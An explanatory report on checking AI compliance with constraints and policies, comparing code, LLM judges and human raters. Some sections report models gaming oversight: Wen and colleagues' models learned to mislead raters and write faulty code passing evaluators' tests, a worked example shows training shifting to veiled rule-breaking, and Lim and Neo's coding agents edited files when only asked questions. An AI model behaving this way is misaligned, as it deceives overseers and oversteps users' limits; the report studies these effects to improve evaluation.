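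Negative wording is only part of the explanation. In a test of nine models, compliance fell from 54.9 to 36.7 per cent when a positive instruction put the number at the end of the sentence. For a constraint on JSON output, models complied more often with the "avoid" version than with the positive one, though they rarely complied with either.

For each of the original six wordings, at least 90 per cent of the judgments by five annotators were that it required exactly N words. All five also read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" that way, yet this wording lowered the models' compliance by 12 percentage points.

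So the wording affects the models' behaviour but not the checker's accuracy. It still matters to anyone who compares models, because a benchmark usually has one fixed wording per constraint, and a different wording can change the ranking even when the checking is perfectly accurate. The most disruptive wording, "Use no word count except N", reversed the order of 24 per cent of the model pairs that Zhan and colleagues could rank, and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first to fifth.

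### Why not let an LLM judge count?

Giving an LLM judge the counts in a checklist is risky, because its count can change from run to run even when its verdict doesn't. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four LLM judges check AI-written performance reviews and career statements, each up to 90 times, and give a reason with every verdict. Agreement between runs on the verdicts was above 99 per cent. But when judges checked whether a review had at most 200 words, the count that a judge cited most often for a given review appeared in only 19 per cent of its runs on average. A judge might find 185 words in one run and 192 in the next.

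Both of those counts are under 200, so the verdict could still be right. Shergadwala measured whether judges gave the same verdict each time, not whether it was correct. When a text is close to the limit, an error of seven words can change the verdict, and the judge's consistency wouldn't reveal the mistake. The judges were fairly old models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer ones may count better, but code is cheaper and counts exactly.

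He recommends code for everything that a program can verify and LLM judges for matters such as tone. He left conditional rules out of the experiment because a judge that sees only the output can't always tell whether the condition was met. If a review lacks the paragraph that eligible employees should get, either the employee wasn't eligible or the model omitted it by mistake. An LLM or a person would need the employee's record to decide. The caretaker's number in the water email is easier to check because the email itself shows whether the condition holds.

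### One criterion at a time

LLM judges do well on many of the checks that code can't do. When Peng and colleagues tested judges with one criterion per call, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports (94.7 per cent) and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding trajectories (89.4 per cent). The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5 per cent.

The hired annotators clearly outperformed GPT-5.4 on the trajectories, though those averages don't show it. The comparison also slightly favours people, because a judge lost a point whenever it was right and both human groups were wrong.

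The judges' typical mistakes were accepting partial evidence as full compliance and adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. In one case, the criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed a response in English because the user had written in English.

Strong judges mostly made different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap in errors was 16 per cent on research reports and 21 per cent on coding trajectories. Suppose overlap means the errors both judges made, as a percentage of all the errors either made. Their average error rate on the reports was about 7.4 per cent, so two judges would both be wrong on about 2 per cent of criteria and disagree on about 11 per cent. A person who settled every disagreement correctly would reduce the error rate from 7.4 to 2 per cent by checking only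 about one criterion in nine.

An overlap of 16 per cent is still more than chance would produce. Independent judges with these error rates would both be wrong on only about half a per cent of criteria. By Kohli's formula, a panel of all three would be worth roughly two independent votes.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority vote helps less. Most of the gain came with three to five votes, and on research reports most judges gained about one percentage point at best. GPT-OSS-120B did worse on trajectories with nine votes. It was usually wrong on a fifth of the criteria, and voting reduced its accuracy on those from 10.5 per cent to zero, as expected when most of the votes are wrong.

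In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on cases chosen to be difficult. They started with 20,685 criteria and had four LLM judges answer each checklist all at once. They discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, then had the judges answer the rest one at a time. Criteria on which the four now agreed became the easy set. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 then judged the others, and the criteria on which these two agreed became the hard set.

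GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent on the easy set and 56 per cent on the hard one, where guessing would give 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better on the hard set. o3 scored highest there, at 85 per cent, but it had helped to set the labels. When two people checked a sample from both sets, they agreed with 85 per cent of the labels, so even a perfect judge might not have scored much higher than o3. These scores are for the disputed minority of criteria, and a judge should be much more accurate on an ordinary checklist.

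Newer models have replaced most of these judges and probably do better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge. Its subtitle describes the result as "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places". Much of its material is essays and chat responses scored for quality, where judges may share more errors than on yes/no constraints. Still, a developer who wants a second judge should measure how often both judges are wrong on the same items before relying on their disagreements to catch errors.

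### Several criteria in one call

Judging each criterion in a separate call takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to process the whole response every time. Peng and colleagues therefore tested six judges on a fifth of their material with several criteria per call. The table shows how the results of four of these judges changed, in percentage points, compared with one criterion per call.

| Judge | Reports, 2 per call | Reports, 4 per call | Trajectories, 2 per call | Trajectories, 4 per call | Trajectories, 5 per call |
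|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

Accuracy changed little on research reports when judges checked several criteria per call, and one judge improved slightly at every batch size. On coding trajectories, all six judges lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call. Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3 per cent on the full set of trajectories, so a loss of 31 points would leave it at about 53 per cent, barely better than guessing.

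Peng and colleagues attribute this to the evidence in a trajectory being scattered over tool calls, edits, failures and repairs. A judge with one criterion can concentrate on the parts that matter for it, but a judge with five has to search the same very long text five times.

The individual numbers are too noisy to show how the loss grows. The trajectory sample had about 170 criteria, of which perhaps 30 were violated. The score averages four categories, and the smallest had about 18 criteria. If three of those were violated, one extra miss would lower the overall score by about four points. Noise may be why Kimi lost less with five criteria than with four, but it can't easily explain why every judge lost so much.

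Pan and colleagues also found that models judged chat responses less accurately when they checked a whole checklist at once. With written reasoning in both cases, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent with one criterion per call and 70 per cent with the whole checklist. An older Qwen model scored 77 and 70 per cent. The study's design exaggerates this gap, because it kept only criteria that had caused disagreement when judges answered whole checklists. In the easy set, the labels were also the answers judges agreed on when they took the criteria one at a time. But the gap also appeared in the hard set, where judges had not agreed even when they took the criteria one at a time.

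This seems to conflict with the banking experiment by Dücker and colleagues, where an LLM judge did about as well with 64 criteria at a time as with four. But their smallest batch was four, so they would not have seen the loss if most of it occurs between one and four criteria.

None of these experiments tested people. A person who checks a trajectory against five criteria can take notes and reread, and she doesn't have to give all her answers in one pass.

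### "Partly" becomes "yes"

Some constraints can be partly met, and language models acting as judges are bad at recognising this. In MCJudgeBench, a test set by Lee and colleagues, judges could answer "yes", "partial" or "no". When the correct answer was "partial", most judges answered "yes" more often than "partial". For example, a judge might pass a summary that leaves out the date of a fire when the user asked for its cause, cost and date.

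The size of this bias is uncertain because there are only 33 "partial" labels, but its direction matches what Peng and colleagues saw when they read the judges' mistakes. One remedy is to make the cause, cost and date separate criteria, which leaves less room for partial compliance.

Most of these judges changed their answers to repeated questions most often when an instruction had two constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest that the number of constraints doesn't measure how ambiguous a judgment is. A list of two may spell out the task in less detail than a longer list, which can leave the line between "yes", "partial" and "no" unclear. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by splitting the same instruction into different numbers of constraints.

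A language model that judges constraints consistently may not judge them accurately. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on only 3 per cent of constraints without reasoning and on 14 per cent with reasoning, but it was more accurate with reasoning. A developer who picks the most consistent judge could therefore end up with one that makes the same errors each time.

Long texts used to be much harder for language models to judge. In 2024, Pham and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether stories and articles of several thousand words met their constraints, and it matched the majority of three human annotators only 39 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority 24 per cent of the time, mostly because it and the annotators differed over whether compliance was full or partial. People in the same project barely agreed with one another, so those figures are weak evidence of who was right.

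### When the AI helps the rater

A developer can also leave the verdict to a person and have a model point out possible problems. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, these critiques were preferred to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", although most of that data wasn't code.

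The critics also invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer into an error she would not have made alone. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer invented ones. The person therefore helped mostly by rejecting false alarms. If this carries over to constraints, a rater with an AI critic should miss fewer violations than she would alone, but she won't find many that the critic overlooked.

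The results are worse when the model proposes the answer itself. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster, and workers adopted so many that their labels came to resemble the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the gold standard for the model, its scores rose steeply, on some labels by more than half of the full scale.

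*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) calls this the rubber-stamp effect and attributes it to time pressure. It recommends that people decide what information a good answer must contain, and that the model only check whether an answer contains it. This avoids rubber-stamping, but the model's mistakes will go undetected unless someone checks a sample of its results.

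A rater who copies an LLM judge's answers may miss fewer violations than she would alone. Suppose she misses 20 per cent on her own and the judge misses 10 per cent. If she copies the judge, she misses 10 per cent, and the help seems to have made her twice as good. If she searched independently and marked everything that either of them found, only 2 per cent would be missed, assuming their misses were unrelated. When she copies, the developer pays for a human rater but gets the judge's labels, which can't be used to test how good the judge is. Peng and colleagues avoided this by forbidding their annotators to look at any judge's answer.

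A milder form of help is for the model to highlight the passage it picks as decisive for a criterion and leave the verdict to the rater. Two of the mistakes in Peng and colleagues' study suggest when this would work. In one, a table row had to include a study's title, a statistical test and a finding on industry diversification, but the judge passed a row without them. If it had highlighted the row, a rater could have seen in seconds what was missing. In the other, all the information in a report had to date from 2019 to 2023. The judge passed the report because the report gave that as its time frame, though some of the evidence was from outside the period. Highlighting the stated time frame would have made the wrong verdict more convincing.

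Highlights should help people check criteria that one passage can satisfy, but may do harm with prohibitions and criteria that apply to the whole text. The freelancers in Pham and colleagues' study highlighted the passages themselves and still agreed very little. No one seems to have tested whether a model's highlights make people more accurate on long checklists.

### Twenty constraints on a swimming course

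A swimming club, invented for this example, gives an AI system its notes on a summer course and asks for a web page for parents. The checklist has 20 criteria, the last two of them implicit. One way to divide them is this:

| Checked by | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Code | 1. 400 to 500 words. 2. Five headings. 3. Headings in the order given. 4. Title of at most 60 characters. 5. No exclamation marks. 6. Phone number exactly once. 7. Booking link included. 8. Price table with four rows. |
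| Two LLM judges | 9. Dates and prices match the notes. 10. Lists everything the notes say to bring. 11. Says that lunch isn't included. 12. Explains the refund rule. 13. Says how well children must be able to swim. 14. Addresses parents, not children. 15. Doesn't mention last year's cancelled course. 16. If it mentions the sibling discount, gives the deadline. |
| A person who knows swimming lessons | 17. Reassuring, without playing down the risks. 18. Safety advice is correct. 19. Doesn't imply one-to-one supervision. 20. Makes clear what to do if a child has asthma. |

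Code should check the order of the headings, because GPT-4o was right on only 61 per cent of ordering criteria in Pan and colleagues' test. Someone should try the programs on a few pages first, because a simple program will report a phone number as missing if the notes give it as 555 0142 and the page has 555-0142.

The two judges come from different companies and get one criterion per call, which makes 16 calls per page. Putting several criteria in one call might do little harm on such a short text, but separate calls cost little compared with paying a person to check. Each judge has to quote the passage it relied on.

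The person answers her four criteria before she sees anything from the judges. Then she settles the judges' disagreements, with both quotations in front of her. If the judges are as accurate as those on the research reports, they will disagree on about one of their eight criteria per page. She will then make about five checks instead of 20, which at half a minute each takes two and a half minutes instead of ten.

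The labels should also be more accurate. If the programs make no errors, the person mislabels 4 per cent of what she checks, and errors on different criteria are independent, this division of labour would get all 20 labels right on 69 per cent of pages, compared with 44 per cent if she worked alone. The disagreements are probably harder than average, though, and if she got a fifth of them wrong, the figure would fall from 69 to about 60 per cent.

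She never sees errors that both judges make, so the club also needs a random audit. For one page in 20, a second person checks all 20 criteria without seeing any verdicts. This adds half a minute per page on average. The audit has to sample randomly from all pages, because a sample of failed or disputed pages would leave out the violations that everyone has missed.

The audit covers 50 of 1,000 pages and 400 of the judges' criteria. The judges should have made the same error on about eight of those. But an auditor who also mislabels 4 per cent will wrongly contradict the judges on about 14 others, so more than half of her objections will be mistaken. A third person has to settle the disagreements before anyone blames the judges. Even then, with only about eight errors to go on, the true rate of shared errors could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 per cent. An audit of this size would reveal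 a judge that had stopped working properly after an update, but not one that had become slightly worse.

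## Can human ratings enforce a long policy on a model?

Each checklist so far has belonged to one instruction, but developers also have standing policies that apply to every response. A system prompt, the text a company puts before each conversation, may limit the topics its assistant can discuss. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and a handbook for raters can run to hundreds of lines. Most of these rules are irrelevant to a particular response, and some conflict, so a rater has to find the ones that matter before she can check the response.

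Suppose a policy has 100 rules and a user asks for a lasagne recipe. Almost none of the rules apply, and the main danger is that the rater forgets one that does, which rereading the response won't fix. If she remembers the relevant rule 75 per cent of the time, and catches 80 per cent of its violations when she does, she catches 60 per cent overall.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) divides the annotator's job into steps: interpreting the request and its context, working out which principles apply, deciding which takes priority, and finally picking a response. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three situations an annotator can face when comparing two responses. If every principle favours the same response, she has nothing to decide. If the principles conflict, she has to rank them herself. If no principle favours either response, she can choose freely. The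 developer can't tell from her choice which situation she was in.

Conflicts are easy to construct. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, telling the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Following the user's instructions may mislead the board.

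### Sparrow and the single rule

DeepMind tried early on to spare raters from having to work out which rule applied. Its chatbot Sparrow answered factual questions and had 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, kept each rule short and made sure a rater could understand it without knowing the others. A rater saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it in a chat, and then said whether it had.

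The researchers used these answers to train a rule model, which estimated the probability that a dialogue broke a given rule. This model could score each of Sparrow's responses on all 23 rules, so no person had to check a response against all of them. Other raters chose the best of several responses, and a preference model learned to predict their choices. Sparrow's reward combined the two models' scores.

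People trying to make the finished model break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. Training on preferences alone made the responses more popular but increased rule violations, so asking people which response they liked best didn't enforce the policy.

Sparrow didn't improve on five rules: those against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suspect they had too little data on these rules, partly because they limited how much upsetting material raters saw. Sparrow could also find web pages that supported a bad answer. Many of the people who chose between responses had never worked on the rule task, so they may have rewarded violations without knowing it.

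The researchers also tested whether specific rules help raters agree. They collected 1,078 dialogues and had people rate them again on every specific rule and on one general rule against harmful statements, with two people judging each rule. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) for whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule, compared with 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) for whether it broke the general rule. Some of the gain may come from the fact that a verdict on "any specific rule" probably combined several people's answers, while a verdict on the general rule probably came from only one person. An alpha of 0.53 is still modest agreement for labels that will be used to train a model.

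Glaese and colleagues limited each rater to five rules per dialogue to avoid fatigue, but they didn't test whether a sixth would have caused problems. At that limit, collecting two full sets of ratings on 24 rules takes ten sittings per dialogue, and the researchers say they didn't usually do this.

The general rule was useful because people who probed for harm of any kind found at least 19 dialogues, out of 566, with harms that no specific rule covered. But they seldom tried to get financial advice out of the model, even though their instructions listed the financial advice rule as an example. The journal reviewers who received a list of reporting items by email may also have made little use of it.

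### Do evaluators agree about published specifications?

Sparrow's rules were short enough to judge separately. OpenAI's specification is longer, and its statements are more involved. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on more than 100 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's statements were Sparrow's 23 rules. LLM judges did most of the scoring, but paid raters, three per response, also judged compliance with individual statements from OpenAI's specification.

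Ahmed and colleagues attribute the human raters' low kappa to most responses being compliant, and they may well be right. If two raters each pass 95 of 100 responses and agree on 92, their kappa is only 0.16. But they would have agreed on just one violation and disagreed on eight responses, so the low kappa also partly reflects real disagreement. A sample with so few violations provides little evidence of whether people recognise them.

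The same project shows how a judge can follow a rule's wording and defeat its purpose. Under one OpenAI statement, the assistant should help prevent imminent harm, but it should also avoid advice that could injure someone if wrong and offer only generic guidance. LLM judges failed responses that explained how to give CPR. A sensible person would probably have passed them, even though that would have been a mistake under the statement's wording.

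Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines, searched systematically for conflicts by generating over 300,000 requests that set one value against another and collecting answers from 12 models. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read OpenAI's complete specification and judged 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. All the study's agreement figures are for these three LLM judges, which agreed with one another on 68 to 77 per cent of responses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Claude flagged 48 per cent of the responses as violating or ambiguous, and the other two flagged about 36 per cent each.

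Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 marked the response as passing because everything in it was accurate. Claude marked it as failing because leaving out two established theories made it less accurate as a whole. Two careful people might disagree in the same way, though the researchers didn't measure that.

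How much such splits matter depends on how the developer combines the judges' verdicts. For the requests where OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of judges found fault with all five models' responses 10 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 49 per cent when one judge's objection was enough. These requests were designed to be difficult, so judges should agree more often on everyday conversations.

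*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports much better agreement. Three experts checked 1,200 responses, each against about 20 rules for its scenario, and made 24,720 judgments. Their kappa with GPT-4.1 was 0.86. The lists were about as long as the ones at the start of this report, so agreement this high means their length probably didn't make the experts careless, unless GPT-4.1 made the same mistakes. But someone had already selected the rules for each scenario. The experts also divided the responses among themselves, so the kappa measures their agreement with a model, not with one another.

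Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people and LLM judges the same long policies. Each policy defined one category of harmful conversation, with decision steps, exceptions and examples, and the harassment policy was over 300 lines long. On non-violent crime, three people did not all agree on 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for three LLM judges. The gaps were much smaller for hate speech (2.3% for people and 1.4% for LLMs) and harassment (4.3% and 3.8%). The test had only 392 conversations, so the difference on harassment is about two conversations.

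Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of the annotators disagreed with most of the models. Some annotators had put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, and not marked it as non-violent crime, although both labels could apply. Others had flagged things that looked harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without following the policy's decision steps. Berlin and Swanda believe the policies exceed what people can hold in working memory. That may explain the skipped steps, but the missing labels look more like a misunderstanding of the task, which better training might have prevented.

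Judges can also all agree and still be wrong. The authors work for Cisco, whose AI security business has a stake in automated labelling. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons of people and models given the same long document.

| Source | Who judged | What they judged against | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaese and colleagues | People | Single rules, at most five per dialogue | Alpha 0.53 |
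| Ahmed and colleagues | People | One statement | Low kappa |
| *Reasoning over Boundaries* | People compared with GPT-4.1 | About 20 rules chosen for the scenario | Kappa 0.86 |
| Berlin and Swanda | Three people | A long policy for each category | Unanimous on 70 to 98% |
| Berlin and Swanda | Three LLM judges | The same policies | Unanimous on 92 to 99% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three LLM judges | OpenAI's whole specification | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |

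*The rows differ in material and in how common violations were, so they don't form a ranking.*

### A checker who forgave harmless edits

People sometimes depart from a rule even when it is short and in front of them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether coding agents do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change. An LLM judge decided whether the agent had broken a rule against "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering".

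One human annotator assessed ten cases from this scenario without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments, documentation or a file of background notes. The annotator didn't count such edits, apparently because they left the program's behaviour unchanged. The rule makes no exception for them, and Lim and Neo followed the rule.

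Three disagreements from one person can't show how often raters do this. Lim and Neo had also chosen borderline cases on purpose, and on two other rules the annotator agreed with the judge in all 18 cases that could be decided. The annotator's looser reading is understandable, since many users wouldn't mind a corrected comment. But with the sample weighted to represent all the audits, only about 55 per cent of the judge's flags would have been upheld under that reading. An agent trained on that annotator's verdicts would have learned to treat a question as permission to edit documentation.

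### What a missed violation teaches

The effect of rater errors on training depends heavily on whether they are random. Suppose a response earns one point when the rater passes it on a rule and nothing when she fails it. A compliant response earns, on average, her specificity. A response that breaks the rule earns 1 − sensitivity. The difference is the model's incentive to comply:

incentive = sensitivity + specificity − 1

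For the invented rater, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, this is 0.77 (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), compared with 1 for a perfect rater. If her errors are random, following the rule still improves the model's ratings on average, but the training signal is weaker. The developer can make up for that by collecting about 1.7 times as many ratings (1/0.77²), provided individual ratings are about equally noisy.

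Now suppose her errors follow a pattern. The rule forbids financial advice, and she catches 95 per cent of open violations, such as "Buy this fund", but only 20 per cent of veiled ones, such as an anecdote about a cousin who got rich from the fund. If four in five violations are open, her average sensitivity is still 0.80, but the incentive to avoid veiled advice is only 0.17, compared with 0.92 for open advice.

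Suppose also that users like getting advice, so that either kind adds 0.3 points to the preference part of the reward. Open advice then lowers the model's reward by a net 0.62 points, while veiled advice raises it by 0.13. Training will tend to replace open advice with veiled advice. Violations will become rare in the rater's records, while her sensitivity falls from 80 towards 20 per cent even though she reads responses the same way as before.

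Collecting more ratings only teaches the model this lesson more reliably. Voting is worse, because a majority of three such raters would catch 10 per cent of veiled violations.

When raters consistently flag acceptable responses, a model trained on their ratings also learns the wrong behavior. For example, a model trained on the CPR verdicts would learn to withhold instructions that could save a life.

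### The experiment on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on rewards derived from people's ratings. The raters in this experiment judged whether one answer was correct, so applying the result to policies with many rules is an inference.

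In the reading task, 35 people with experience in work such as teaching or editing had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They saw the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. The researchers compared people's verdicts on a model's output from before and after training. They trained the reading model once with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and once with one based on general chat preferences.

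| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues use "false positives" for what this report calls misses. In all three cases, people approved of the models' output more often after training, although it was hardly more correct. Less effort doesn't explain this, since people checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

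The programming task shows how a reward can miss the same errors that raters miss. In a pilot study, people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write faulty programs that also passed the evaluators' own tests, and its code became harder to read. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less.

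Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the reading questions could not be answered from the text. It had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. For the reading questions, the reward model never saw the passage. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on finding it, it can improve only by sounding convincing.

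They then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern didn't return, so the missing text can't fully explain that pattern.

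Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the other two models. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real supervisors can't check everything either. But they hadn't said so in their paper, where they presented the set-up as ordinary practice.

The table still shows that real people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. This is poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect, but better evidence of what happens when errors go undetected and persuasive responses earn more reward. A rater with a long policy and ten minutes per task could end up rewarding responses this way if she never reaches the rule that the response breaks.

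### Would it work with a hundred rules?

Sparrow gives the best reason to think that rule-by-rule rating can scale. A rater needs to know only one rule at a time, and the rule model applies her judgments to responses she hasn't seen. In one test, the rule model was trained on only about 380 dialogues. Given a pair of dialogues, one that broke at least one rule and one that broke none, it identified which was which 85 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on the same dialogues with only "safe" or "unsafe" labels did so 77 per cent of the time. With half the data, the figures were 81 and 69 per cent.

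The amount of work also looks manageable. If each rule needed 500 five-minute conversations, 100 rules would take about 4,200 hours, or a little over two years' work for one person. Adding a rule would require only 500 more conversations.

Raters have to provoke violations in those conversations, as Sparrow's raters did, because a random sample would contain too few. If a rule applies to one response in 200 and the model breaks it in 5 per cent of those, there is one violation in 4,000 responses, and a random 500 would probably contain none. But raters can provoke only the kinds of violation they think of and recognise. The veiled financial advice would be missing from the data or mislabelled.

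Conflicts are a more basic obstacle, because a rater who sees only one rule can't say which of two should give way. In the earlier example of the paragraph for the board, one rater checks whether the response follows the user's instructions and fails the version with a caveat, while another checks whether it misleads anyone and fails the version without one. Both raters are right, and if the rules count equally, each version gets one pass and one fail. The preference score then decides between them, so the policy has no influence on the case it was supposed to settle. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and although most pairs will never conflict, nobody can be sure in advance which ones will.

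The developer can write a ruling for each conflict, for example that the assistant must not mislead third parties even if the user asks it to. Berlin and Swanda do this by running several LLM judges on real conversations, looking at where the judges disagree, and having a person approve a change to the policy. This greatly reduced disagreement among the models. But 191 disagreements remained among the three strongest models, and in most of those they sampled, each model cited a different provision of the same document. Every new ruling also makes the policy longer, and Berlin and Swanda consider it too expensive to retrain annotators after each revision.

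People therefore seem better suited to writing the rulings than to applying all of them. Their ratings can probably enforce a rule that stands alone and whose violations they can recognise. For other rules, the developer needs a way to find out which violations the raters miss. Experts could check one sample of responses before training and another afterwards, with no time limit and with the relevant rules already picked out for them. If the ordinary raters catch a smaller share of the violations experts find after training than before it, the model may have learned to break the rules in ways the raters don't notice.
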